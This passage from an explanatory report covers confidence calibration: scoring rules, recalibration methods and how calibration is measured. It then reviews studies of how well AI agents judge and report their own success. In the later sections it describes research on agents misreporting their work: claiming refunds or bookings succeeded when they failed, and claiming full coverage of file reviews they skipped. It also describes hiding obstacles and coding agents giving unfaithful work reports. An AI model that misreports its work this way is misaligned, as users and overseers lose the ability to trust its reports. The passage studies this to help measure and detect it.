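The last term does not depend on s, and the term before it is smallest when s = p. Someone who believes 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.20 for stating 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating your actual belief minimizes your expected penalty. Cross-entropy is also proper. The average of |s − y| is not, although it looks just as reasonable. Under that rule, the same person expects a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%, so they can lower their expected penalty by claiming certainty.

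### Recalibration

Developers can often correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the classifier. They use cases with known outcomes that were not in the training data to fit a function that converts old scores into new ones.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It takes the raw score z from before the squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, and computes a new score:

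q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

The developers choose a and b to minimize cross-entropy on the held-out cases. For the escrow classifier, a = 2 and b = −1.5 would roughly fit the table above. A score of 0.65 then becomes 0.43, and 0.98 becomes 0.998.

If a is positive, recalibrating keeps the claims in the same order, but the threshold has to change. The old threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a new score of 0.95. If the service left its threshold at 0.9, it would start paying claims that used to score as little as 0.86.

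Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old score should never lead to a lower new one. For example, suppose the parcels in five held-out claims, ordered from lowest to highest score, were missing, delivered, missing, delivered and delivered. The program starts with these outcomes as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, with 1 for delivered and 0 for missing. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so it replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With more claims, it repeats this step until no value is lower than the one before it. Five claims are far too few, since the result would treat every high score as certainty.

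Isotonic regression's extra flexibility over Platt scaling can matter. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which Platt scaling leaves the scores miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no curve of the shape it uses fits. For isotonic regression, they prove an upper bound on one kind of calibration error, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the number of held-out cases grows.

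Temperature scaling, which is for classifiers with several options, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In the earlier photo example, the raw scores were 4, 1 and 0, and the top output was 93.6%. A temperature of 2 halves the raw scores to 2, 0.5 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the top output falls to 7.39 / 10.04 = 73.6%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the classifier's choice and accuracy don't change. As with Platt scaling, the developers pick the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out cases.

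### Have neural networks become overconfident?

Guo and colleagues, who made temperature scaling popular, were surprised to find a newer neural network poorly calibrated, because research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a newer 110-layer network on sorting small images into 100 categories. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

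"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that large networks become overconfident because, even after they classify nearly all their training images correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing their scores closer to 100%. In one training run, the share of new images that the network got wrong fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was often the most effective remedy tested.

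*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that calibration did not keep getting worse as accuracy improved, as many people had expected it to. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images but better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. The amount of training data explained little of the difference in calibration. When the researchers increased one model's initial training set from 1.3 million images to 300 million, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 0.018. They suspected that network design mattered more.

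Some neural networks in 2017 were overconfident, but not all neural networks are. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular system, including a current language model, is overconfident has to measure its calibration.

### Calibrated scores can be useless

If the escrow service gave every claim a score of 0.98, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 98% of claims are true, but they would be useless for finding false claims. The resolution term of the Brier score, which measures how well scores separate true claims from false ones, is zero for any constant score.

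A classifier can also separate true claims from false ones perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every true claim 0.6 and every false claim 0.4. Recalibration could fix this classifier by changing 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, but it can't help the constant classifier, which gives true and false claims the same score.

A forecaster can lower their measured calibration error by withholding information. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an ECE close to zero in a large sample. One who knows and states each true probability never gives the same number twice. Without bins, each forecast is compared with a single event that either happened or did not, so the gap between forecast and outcome is always at least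 one third. Sorting the forecasts into bins reduces the penalty but does not remove the incentive to withhold information.

Hartline and colleagues designed a measure without this flaw. For each boundary between 0 and 1, it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome separately for forecasts below and above the boundary. It squares the two sums, adds them, and divides by the square of the number of cases, then averages the result over all boundaries. A forecaster's expected error on this measure is lowest when they state the true probabilities. The Brier score has that property too, but it does not measure calibration alone. A calibrated forecaster who faces only events with an 80% chance will still have a Brier score of about 0.16, however many cases there are.

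A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a service's confidence scores are useful. The service should also publish its Brier score, alongside the 0.0196 it would get by always reporting 0.98.

### Errors within groups

Confidence scores can be calibrated overall but wrong for every subgroup. Suppose a system gives a 90% score to 1,000 claims that a parcel was delivered, and 900 of the parcels arrived. 800 of the claims are for houses, where 760 parcels arrived (95%), and 200 are for apartment buildings, where 140 arrived (70%). The reliability diagram for all the claims shows a point exactly on the diagonal, but a buyer in an apartment building who sees "90%" has a 30% chance of a missing parcel, three times what the score implies.

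Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, as well as overall. One way to achieve this is to find a combination of group and score where the average score is too far from the observed share, shift those scores to match, and repeat. Here the program would change 90% to 70% for apartment buildings and to 95% for houses. Each shift lowers the Brier score, so the process has to end.

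Someone still has to choose the groups, and Gopalan and Hu say the choice depends on the available data and computing power. If the service had not recorded the type of building, it could not have found this error. Dividing the claims into more groups also leaves fewer claims in each, which makes the observed shares less certain.

Combining confidence scores from different stages of a task can also hide overconfidence at one stage. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured the confidence of AI agents at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps. Some overconfidence appeared only late in a task and was hidden when all the points were combined. They also show that calibrated scores for individual steps do not give a calibrated score for the whole task. If an agent gives each of two steps a 90% chance of success, and each succeeds 90% of the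 time, both succeed in 80% to 90% of tasks, depending on how often the failures coincide.

### The choice of bins

The researcher's choice of boundaries between bins can change the ECE drastically. Gopalan and Hu describe an extreme case, simplified here with round numbers. A system gives 1,000 false claims a score of 49% and 1,000 true claims a score of 51%. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two groups. Each has a gap of 49 points, so the ECE is 0.49. With eleven equal bins, the middle one runs from 45.5% to 54.5% and contains all 2,000 claims. Their average score is 50% and half of them are true, so the ECE is 0.

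Both figures are calculated correctly. The system is badly miscalibrated if we treat 49% and 51% as different scores, but perfectly calibrated if we round both to 50%.

If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 claims a score of 90%, the share that are correct will typically differ from 90% by two or three points by chance. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each gap, so these differences do not cancel out. A small test can easily produce an ECE of 0.03 for such a system.

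Narrower bins and more data help in ordinary cases, but no method of estimating calibration error from a sample is accurate for every possible system, however large the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof of this and proposes a measure that needs no bins. The measure sorts the cases by score, takes the difference between outcome and score for each, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. Neighbours in the list have almost the same score, so any miscalibration affects both, while chance differences are independent and average out. For the 2,000 outputs scored 90% and 70%, the result would be about 0.0018, the same as the reliability part of the Brier score. On average, the measure never overstates the squared calibration error, but it can understate it if the error jumps erratically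 between neighbouring scores.

### The highest scores

Calibration averaged over all cases is a poor guide to the scores on which an irreversible payment depends. If a system gives 10,000 outputs a score of 99.9% and is calibrated, about 10 will be wrong. Suppose 30 are wrong, and each releases $5,000 to a fraudster. The losses are $150,000 instead of the expected $50,000, yet most people would call the calibration excellent, because the share of correct outputs is 99.7%, only 0.2 percentage points below the score.

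The earlier gap of six points caused a smaller proportional increase in errors. Among 1,000 outputs scored 90%, it raised the number of errors from 100 to 160, or by 60%. Near 100%, a tiny gap can multiply the error rate because so few errors are expected. Such a gap also barely changes the Brier score, since a gap of 0.002 adds only 0.000004 to the reliability part. A service that pays on high scores should therefore count the errors among them separately and compare the count with the number it expected, which requires a large test.

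At this level, mistakes in the labels matter as much as mistakes by the system. If 10 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, but staff also mark 20 correct ones as wrong, the test will show 30 errors and the system will look overconfident. Mislabelling can also make a system look better than it is, as when the escrow service counts a buyer's silence as delivery. If 980 of 1,000 claims with a score of 98% end without a complaint, the scores look perfectly calibrated. But if 15 of those 980 buyers never received their parcel, and all 20 complaints were justified, only 96.5% of the parcels arrived. Recalibrating on the same records would not help, because the scores already match them.

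### Can calibration guarantee good decisions?

Calibrated scores are useful to anyone who acts on them. Gopalan and Hu present a theorem that someone with only a calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than to treat it as the true probability, whatever they stand to gain or lose. For example, someone who considers getting wet nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing does best to take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is 10% or higher. The forecaster does not need to know that person's preferences.

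The harm from miscalibrated forecasts depends on the decision they inform. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or higher loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change their choices. Someone with a threshold of 30% is worse off because they carry an umbrella on days when the real chance of rain is 20%.

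Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most that anyone could lose on average by trusting the forecasts as they are instead of making the best use of them. To put all decisions on one scale, they set the difference between the best and worst possible results to 1. The loss is then between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.03 means a loss between 0.0009 and 0.06.

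A good Brier score does not provide the same protection. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that optimising forecasts for one scoring rule cannot guarantee good results for every user. Protecting every user can also weaken the incentive to be honest. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), stating the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty under each proper scoring rule separately, but not necessarily under a measure that takes the worst result over all of them.

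A calibration measure should ideally be actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable, meaning that people can estimate it from a limited sample. Rossellini and colleagues point out that these aims conflict. Expected calibration error is actionable but not testable in general. They propose the cutoff calibration error, which is the largest total error over any range of scores. It is testable, and a low value guarantees nearly the best result among rules that act when the score is above some threshold. The guarantee does not cover rules such as taking an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but hardly anyone would use those.

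*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can be testable and also protect everyone who uses the exact scores. In a finite sample, every score may be different, so it is always possible to find a better action for each case in hindsight, even if the forecasts were perfect. The paper's main result is that a measure can have both properties if people round the scores before acting. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, also determines how coarsely to round. If its value is α, anyone who rounds as instructed loses at most 4α on average compared with the best use of the rounded scores. The error in estimating α shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, which is close to the best possible, so quadrupling the sample about halves the error. The best earlier measures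 with the same protection needed eight times as many cases to halve it.

This is an advance for users who face many different decisions, but it offers little to a service that makes large, irreversible payments. With α = 0.02, the guarantee allows an average loss of 0.08. If the best and worst results of a claim differ by $200, this loss averages $16 per claim. The escrow service's 100 wrong payments, at $200 each, cost it only 20 cents per claim. The rounding is also too coarse for the highest scores. At α = 0.02, scores become multiples of 1/64, so 99.7% and 99.9% each become either 98.4% or 100%.

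## How well do current AI models judge their own chances of being right?

For several years, researchers have compared how confident language models are with how well they perform. More recently, they have done the same for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in many steps.

### Before agents

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The training penalty, cross-entropy, pushes its token probabilities towards real frequencies. In early tests in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that models were largely calibrated about their own knowledge, according to Aggarwal's *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026).

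Developers then usually train the model to produce the kind of answers that people prefer when they compare several. This training makes the model less well calibrated, which Aggarwal lists among the well-studied problems of language models. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. If raters nearly always prefer A to the alternative, training pushes its probability towards 100%, though A is still right only 70% of the time.

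Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know".

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and paying refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Each model attempted every task five times. After an agent finished, the researchers asked it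 to review its work and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Calibration improved noticeably. Older models often gave high scores to work that had failed, while the scores of newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were much closer to their actual success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination, the ability to tell successful work from failed work, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

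Three models illustrate the change on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its results for GPT-5.2. The calibration errors and Brier scores have been converted so that lower is better. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures discrimination and is 0.5 for random scores.

| Model | Released | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
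|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.671 | 0.411 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.272 | 0.567 | 0.305 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.110 | 0.720 | 0.156 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its attempts. Giving every attempt a confidence score of 79.5% would produce a Brier score of 0.163, so GPT-5.5's own scores were only slightly more useful than that constant. The top-ranked agent on GAIA improved more on a constant forecast. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists its calibration error as 0.03, its AUROC as 0.80 and its Brier score as 0.16, compared with 0.22 for a constant forecast at its success rate of 68.5%.

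The τ-bench figures are based on few failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks improved the measured calibration. GPT-5.5 failed about 27 of its 130 attempts (five per task), probably many of them on the same few tasks. The paper also describes the τ-bench results inconsistently. The main text reports better discrimination in recent models, but a figure caption describes most models' confidence as uninformative about correctness.

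An agent can succeed at most tasks and still be poor at recognizing its own failures. In the combined results of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent with the highest success rate, 80%, had an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15 agents. Having a person review that agent's least confident work would catch few more failures than reviewing work picked at random.

### Using the whole record of an attempt

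Asking the model is the simplest way to get a confidence score, but other methods can do better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared several methods on agents that answered short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC for four of them.

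| Source of the score | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| A calibrator for the whole attempt | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

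The calibrator starts from 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and how the attempt begins and ends. It selects some of these and combines them using the same S-shaped formula as the small delivery classifier, with weights fitted to past attempts with known outcomes.

The calibrator had the best figures on all three tests, but the drop in ECE on HLE, from 0.656 to 0.031, overstates the gain. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. When most attempts fail, as they do on this test, a calibrator can achieve a low ECE by giving nearly every attempt a low score. The AI judge that decided which attempts had succeeded also agreed with human experts only 90–95% of the time, so the uncertainty in the labels is larger than the reported ECE of 0.031.

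Many users cannot use this method with the strongest models because most commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, as Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Sampling several answers at every step multiplies the number of model calls, and training a calibrator requires labelled attempts. The remaining option is to ask the agent how confident it is.

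Matsnev suggests asking for two numbers instead of one: how confident the agent is in its next action, and how likely it is that the user's request lacks important details. This helps distinguish doubt that calls for more evidence, such as when a doorstep photo is blurred, from doubt that calls for a question to the seller, such as when the seller's agreement doesn't name a delivery address. Matsnev tested the idea with five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated household chores where half of the requests were incomplete. On average, the F1 score was 73% higher with two numbers than with a single confidence number. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests that the agents questioned with the share of their questions that were warranted.

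### One step and the whole task

An agent's "99%" may refer to its next action or to the whole task. If a task needs 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, all 50 are right only about 60% of the time. The agent's real chance of completing the task can be higher, because it can notice and repair mistakes, or lower, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely. It may also be unclear what counts as a correct step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, notes that long tasks usually have many valid routes, so several actions may be right at the same point.

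Hathidara therefore had agents state, at every step, the chance that the current attempt would succeed. The main live experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld.

Before any special training, the agent completed 20% of its attempts. Its confidence during the first three steps was useful for ranking attempts by their likelihood of success, with an AUROC of 0.69. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts. But the agent's probability estimates were far too high. Over all steps, its estimated chance of success averaged 47.5%, while only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts.

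That share is lower than the 20% success rate because failed attempts take more steps. For example, if 20 attempts succeed after 12 steps each and 80 fail after 50, successful attempts account for 240 of the 4,240 steps, which is also 5.7%. The step count therefore predicts failure well, and it ranked whole attempts better than the agent's stated confidence did. In experiments with four other models, Lin and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

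Hathidara then trained the agent with a reward based on the Brier score, which compared its confidence at each step with the final result. Across four versions, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that success was rare, since its average confidence fell to between 8% and 16%. Early AUROC also rose to between 0.74 and 0.79, which lower average confidence cannot explain because AUROC measures ranking.

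The trained agent could tell sooner which tasks were too hard for it, but it was no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second simulation, TextWorld, it improved at this during the first few steps. An operator deciding whether to restart an attempt needs the agent to be able to tell good attempts from bad ones, and the evidence that it can so far comes from one small model in one simulation.

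### Questions that nobody can answer

Aggarwal studied whether models decline to answer when nobody can know the answer. In the 40 main cases, Aggarwal asked whether a share's price would be higher ten trading days later, and half of the prices rose and half fell. The prompt described the model as an analyst's assistant with a client waiting, and offered a web search that could not reveal future prices. The model could predict a rise or fall and give a probability, search, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any such prediction as a commitment.

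| What 12 models saw | Commitment rate |
|---|---:|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market data | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The full panel added technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and volumes, and a label for the state of the market. Models answered far more often with it, but the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. In this sample, their answers scored worse than always saying 50% would have, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. The models mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a few market reversals could have made many of them wrong at once.

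Most of the models could recognise an unpredictable question when told to check for one. When Aggarwal instructed them to decide first whether the question was predictable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel in view, and they answered fewer than 1% of the questions they had called unpredictable. The instruction reduced the rate at which they committed to an answer from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a message of the same length telling them to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. In a separate run, models made one mistake in 859 answers to questions that the data could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

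Aggarwal next used 24 new market events to test whether the data had to be true to make models commit more often. Models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the six technical indicators with values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false. The paper sometimes describes the 24.5% result as having "no panel", but the short panel contained prices and two indicators.

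Aggarwal's experiment shows that an agent's readiness to act is no evidence that its data are true. It does not establish Aggarwal's broader conclusion that authoritative presentation, rather than information, triggers the decision to act. The false numbers were plausible and consistent with one another, so the models had no way to detect them. A model that wrongly treated technical indicators as predictive of prices would respond the same way to true and false panels, whether or not the professional layout affected it.

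Aggarwal acknowledges several weaknesses:

- Three Claude models account for most of the effect in the false-data experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the full one and 70.8% with false indicators. Four of the 12 models never committed, and three nearly always did.
- Rates for the same model vary widely between sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 committed in 12.5% of cases with the full panel in this experiment, and in 86.1% of cases in another set about cryptocurrency, sports and weather.
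- The weather panels included a real forecast of the chance of rain, so a model that repeated the forecast may have been behaving correctly.
- Aggarwal chose the margin for treating true and false panels as equivalent after seeing the estimate.

The scoring also makes the gap between belief and action look wider. An answer of 52% counts as a commitment, though it gives the client barely more information than a refusal. If only answers at least 15 percentage points from 50% count, the rate with a full panel is 7.5%. The prompt required a probability only if the model chose to answer, so the models' beliefs when they declined are largely unknown.

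Even so, the decision to answer matters when software acts on it. A program that placed a trade whenever the agent made a call would trade about eight times as often with the panel as without it, though the average stated probabilities would change little. Developers therefore have to test how often an agent acts when it should hold back, as well as whether its percentages are accurate.

Aggarwal trained a small model to show this restraint, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The trained model made no commitments on the original 40 cases. But when a prompt left no room for reasoning, it became overconfident on questions it should have been able to answer. Its average confidence was 84%, but only 57% of its answers were right. This was probably partly because its training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% and 10%.

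### Why some studies find improvement and others overconfidence

The studies asked for confidence at different times and about different events.

| Study | When the model gave a number | What the number was about | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | After finishing a task | Whether the finished work was right | 15 commercial models from 2024 to 2026 |
| Hathidara | At every step | Whether the attempt would succeed | Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters |
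| Aggarwal | Before the event | What would happen in the world | 12 models from several developers |

After finishing a task, an agent has some evidence of whether it succeeded, from any error messages and the customer's replies. It has none of this evidence at the first step. In a test on 64 tasks, Hathidara's untrained agent gave its chance of success as exactly 50% every time at the first step when it was set to always choose its most probable words. More reflection would not help with Aggarwal's share prices.

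Task difficulty also affects calibration error, which complicates the evidence of progress. The weakest agent in Princeton's tracker succeeded 16.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.64. If that error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%. An agent that gave 81% to every answer and succeeded 80% of the time would have a calibration error of only 0.01, even though it was no better at judging its own work. Some of the improvement since 2024 may therefore have come from success rates rising to match confidence that was already high. Claude Opus 4.7's underconfidence on GAIA suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since rising success rates can reveal low confidence but can't cause it.

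AUROC doesn't rise just because an agent succeeds more often, so it is a better measure than calibration of whether agents recognise their own failures. It has improved more slowly and less consistently than calibration.

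## When an AI agent reports success, how often is it true?

Agents usually finish a task by writing a message such as "Your refund has been processed", without giving a confidence percentage. A customer or another program then acts on that message. A false success report is a message in which the agent claims it did or checked something when the records show that it did not.

### How an agent writes its closing message

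Suppose the escrow service uses an agent to handle complaints, and a buyer asks for a $40 refund. The language model inside the agent writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a program and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the refund program and adds the program's output to the text that the model receives next. The model can then make another call. If it writes a plain message instead, the software ends the task and shows the message to the buyer.

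The model composes that message one token at a time from the text it has received, which includes the buyer's request, its own calls and the replies. Writing the message doesn't involve checking the buyer's account. The model can write "Your refund has been processed" even if the refund program returned "request received, awaiting approval", returned an error or was never called. An agent can get better evidence by looking up the account with another call before it finishes, but it still writes the closing message afterwards.

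The buyer usually sees only the message. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, express the problem with a function Φ that equals 1 if a task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it does not. They define "upward deception" as

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(full record, goal)

which means that the report looks like success and the record shows failure. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When agents could not open the file they were supposed to read, GPT-4.1 failed to mention it in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate, and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. The obstacles were deliberate, so these rates don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

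### Claims about the outcome

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the state of a database. Its main data are 9,876 attempts at customer service tasks by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The tasks come from tau2-bench, which, like its predecessor τ-bench, judges each attempt by the final state of the database. Advani searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed attempts for claims of success, such as "has been cancelled", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot".

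| Type of task | Attempts | Failures | Failures with a false claim of success | Success reports that were false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, assuming every successful attempt ended with a report of success. If a service relies on the agent's message to check whether an attempt succeeded, that check has a false acceptance rate of 45% (the share of failed attempts reported as successes) and a false discovery rate of 11% (the share of reported successes that were failures). A customer who has just read "your flight has been changed" needs the second rate, because it is the chance that such a report is false.

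In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently. This may discourage false claims, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and had only 15 false reports.

The share of failures in which the agent falsely reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked, without a check of whether it had.

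Advani labelled 200 of the failures by hand and agreed with the automatic labels in 91.5% of cases. The method can still misclassify an accurate message. If an agent pays a refund that the airline's rules forbid and then reports it, the report is true even though the refund should not be in the database.

A second part of the study used AppWorld, a set of tasks in apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a status. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. The 75.8% is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

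### Claims about the work

An agent can also misdescribe how it did a task, whether or not the result is good. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, in which agents review collections of files. In one review they look for security problems in a billing service's code, and in another they check mathematical proofs. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, did five reviews 20 times each, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the five reviews. This gave a total of 1,140 runs.

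The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tool results contained at least one line found in no other file. They also planted defects in the files and recorded which of the defects each agent reported. The files together fit within every model's input limit.

| What the agent did | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
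| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed to have covered them all | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents opened every file in 32.1% of reviews. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, agents claimed full coverage in 52.8% and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. A claim of full coverage was more likely to be false than true, since there were 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones.

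Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The difference came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. But a user who reads such an admission knows that someone still has to check the skipped files.

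Dividing the work among several agents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and instructs. Requiring subagents generally increased the number of complete reviews. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the main agent either claimed full coverage or hid the gap. A main agent that delegates has to rely on its subagents' reports, which can also be false.

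The rates apply to long, tedious reviews of large collections with scattered evidence. Smyth and colleagues chose these collections partly because agents did not reliably make false claims when reviewing simpler ones. They also developed the reviews mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Reports from real software projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents working for real developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They took one report from each sampled session and compared its claims with the records from before the report. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted or did not support it.

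Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. This percentage counts reports, and a report with more claims has more chances to include an error. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their detector imply that about one in five individual claims was unfaithful. Some errors were minor, such as describing a list as having "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button.

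The 37% describes this sample and is not an estimate for coding agents in general. Developers who publish their logs are early adopters working on public code, and companies' private projects may differ.

Yang and colleagues also collected reports that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In one case, a contributor had opened a pull request, which asks a project to accept changes from the contributor's own copy of the code. The changes conflicted with newer code, and the user wanted the agent to resolve the conflict. The agent merged the two versions, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done".

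The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which changed nothing. It then discovered that it had been uploading to the main project, while the pull request tracked the contributor's copy. It uploaded the merged code to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request contained it and showed no conflicts.

The merge, the tests and the first upload had all happened, but none of them showed that the pull request had changed. Of the 339 claims the researchers classified in this collection, 69.3% overstated success in this way. After a report was challenged, the user needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with it.

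Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found 6,623 accounts of failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. In 679 of them, the agent had misreported its own actions. This collection leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Counting complaints is therefore a poor way to estimate how common false reports are.

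### Can software spot a false report?

Developers often use a second language model as a judge, which reads the record of an attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with several sets of instructions and measured their AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best result was 0.64, against 0.5 for guessing, so that judge would rank about 36 of 100 such pairs the wrong way round. Giving the judges the full requirements of each task did not raise the best result above 0.64.

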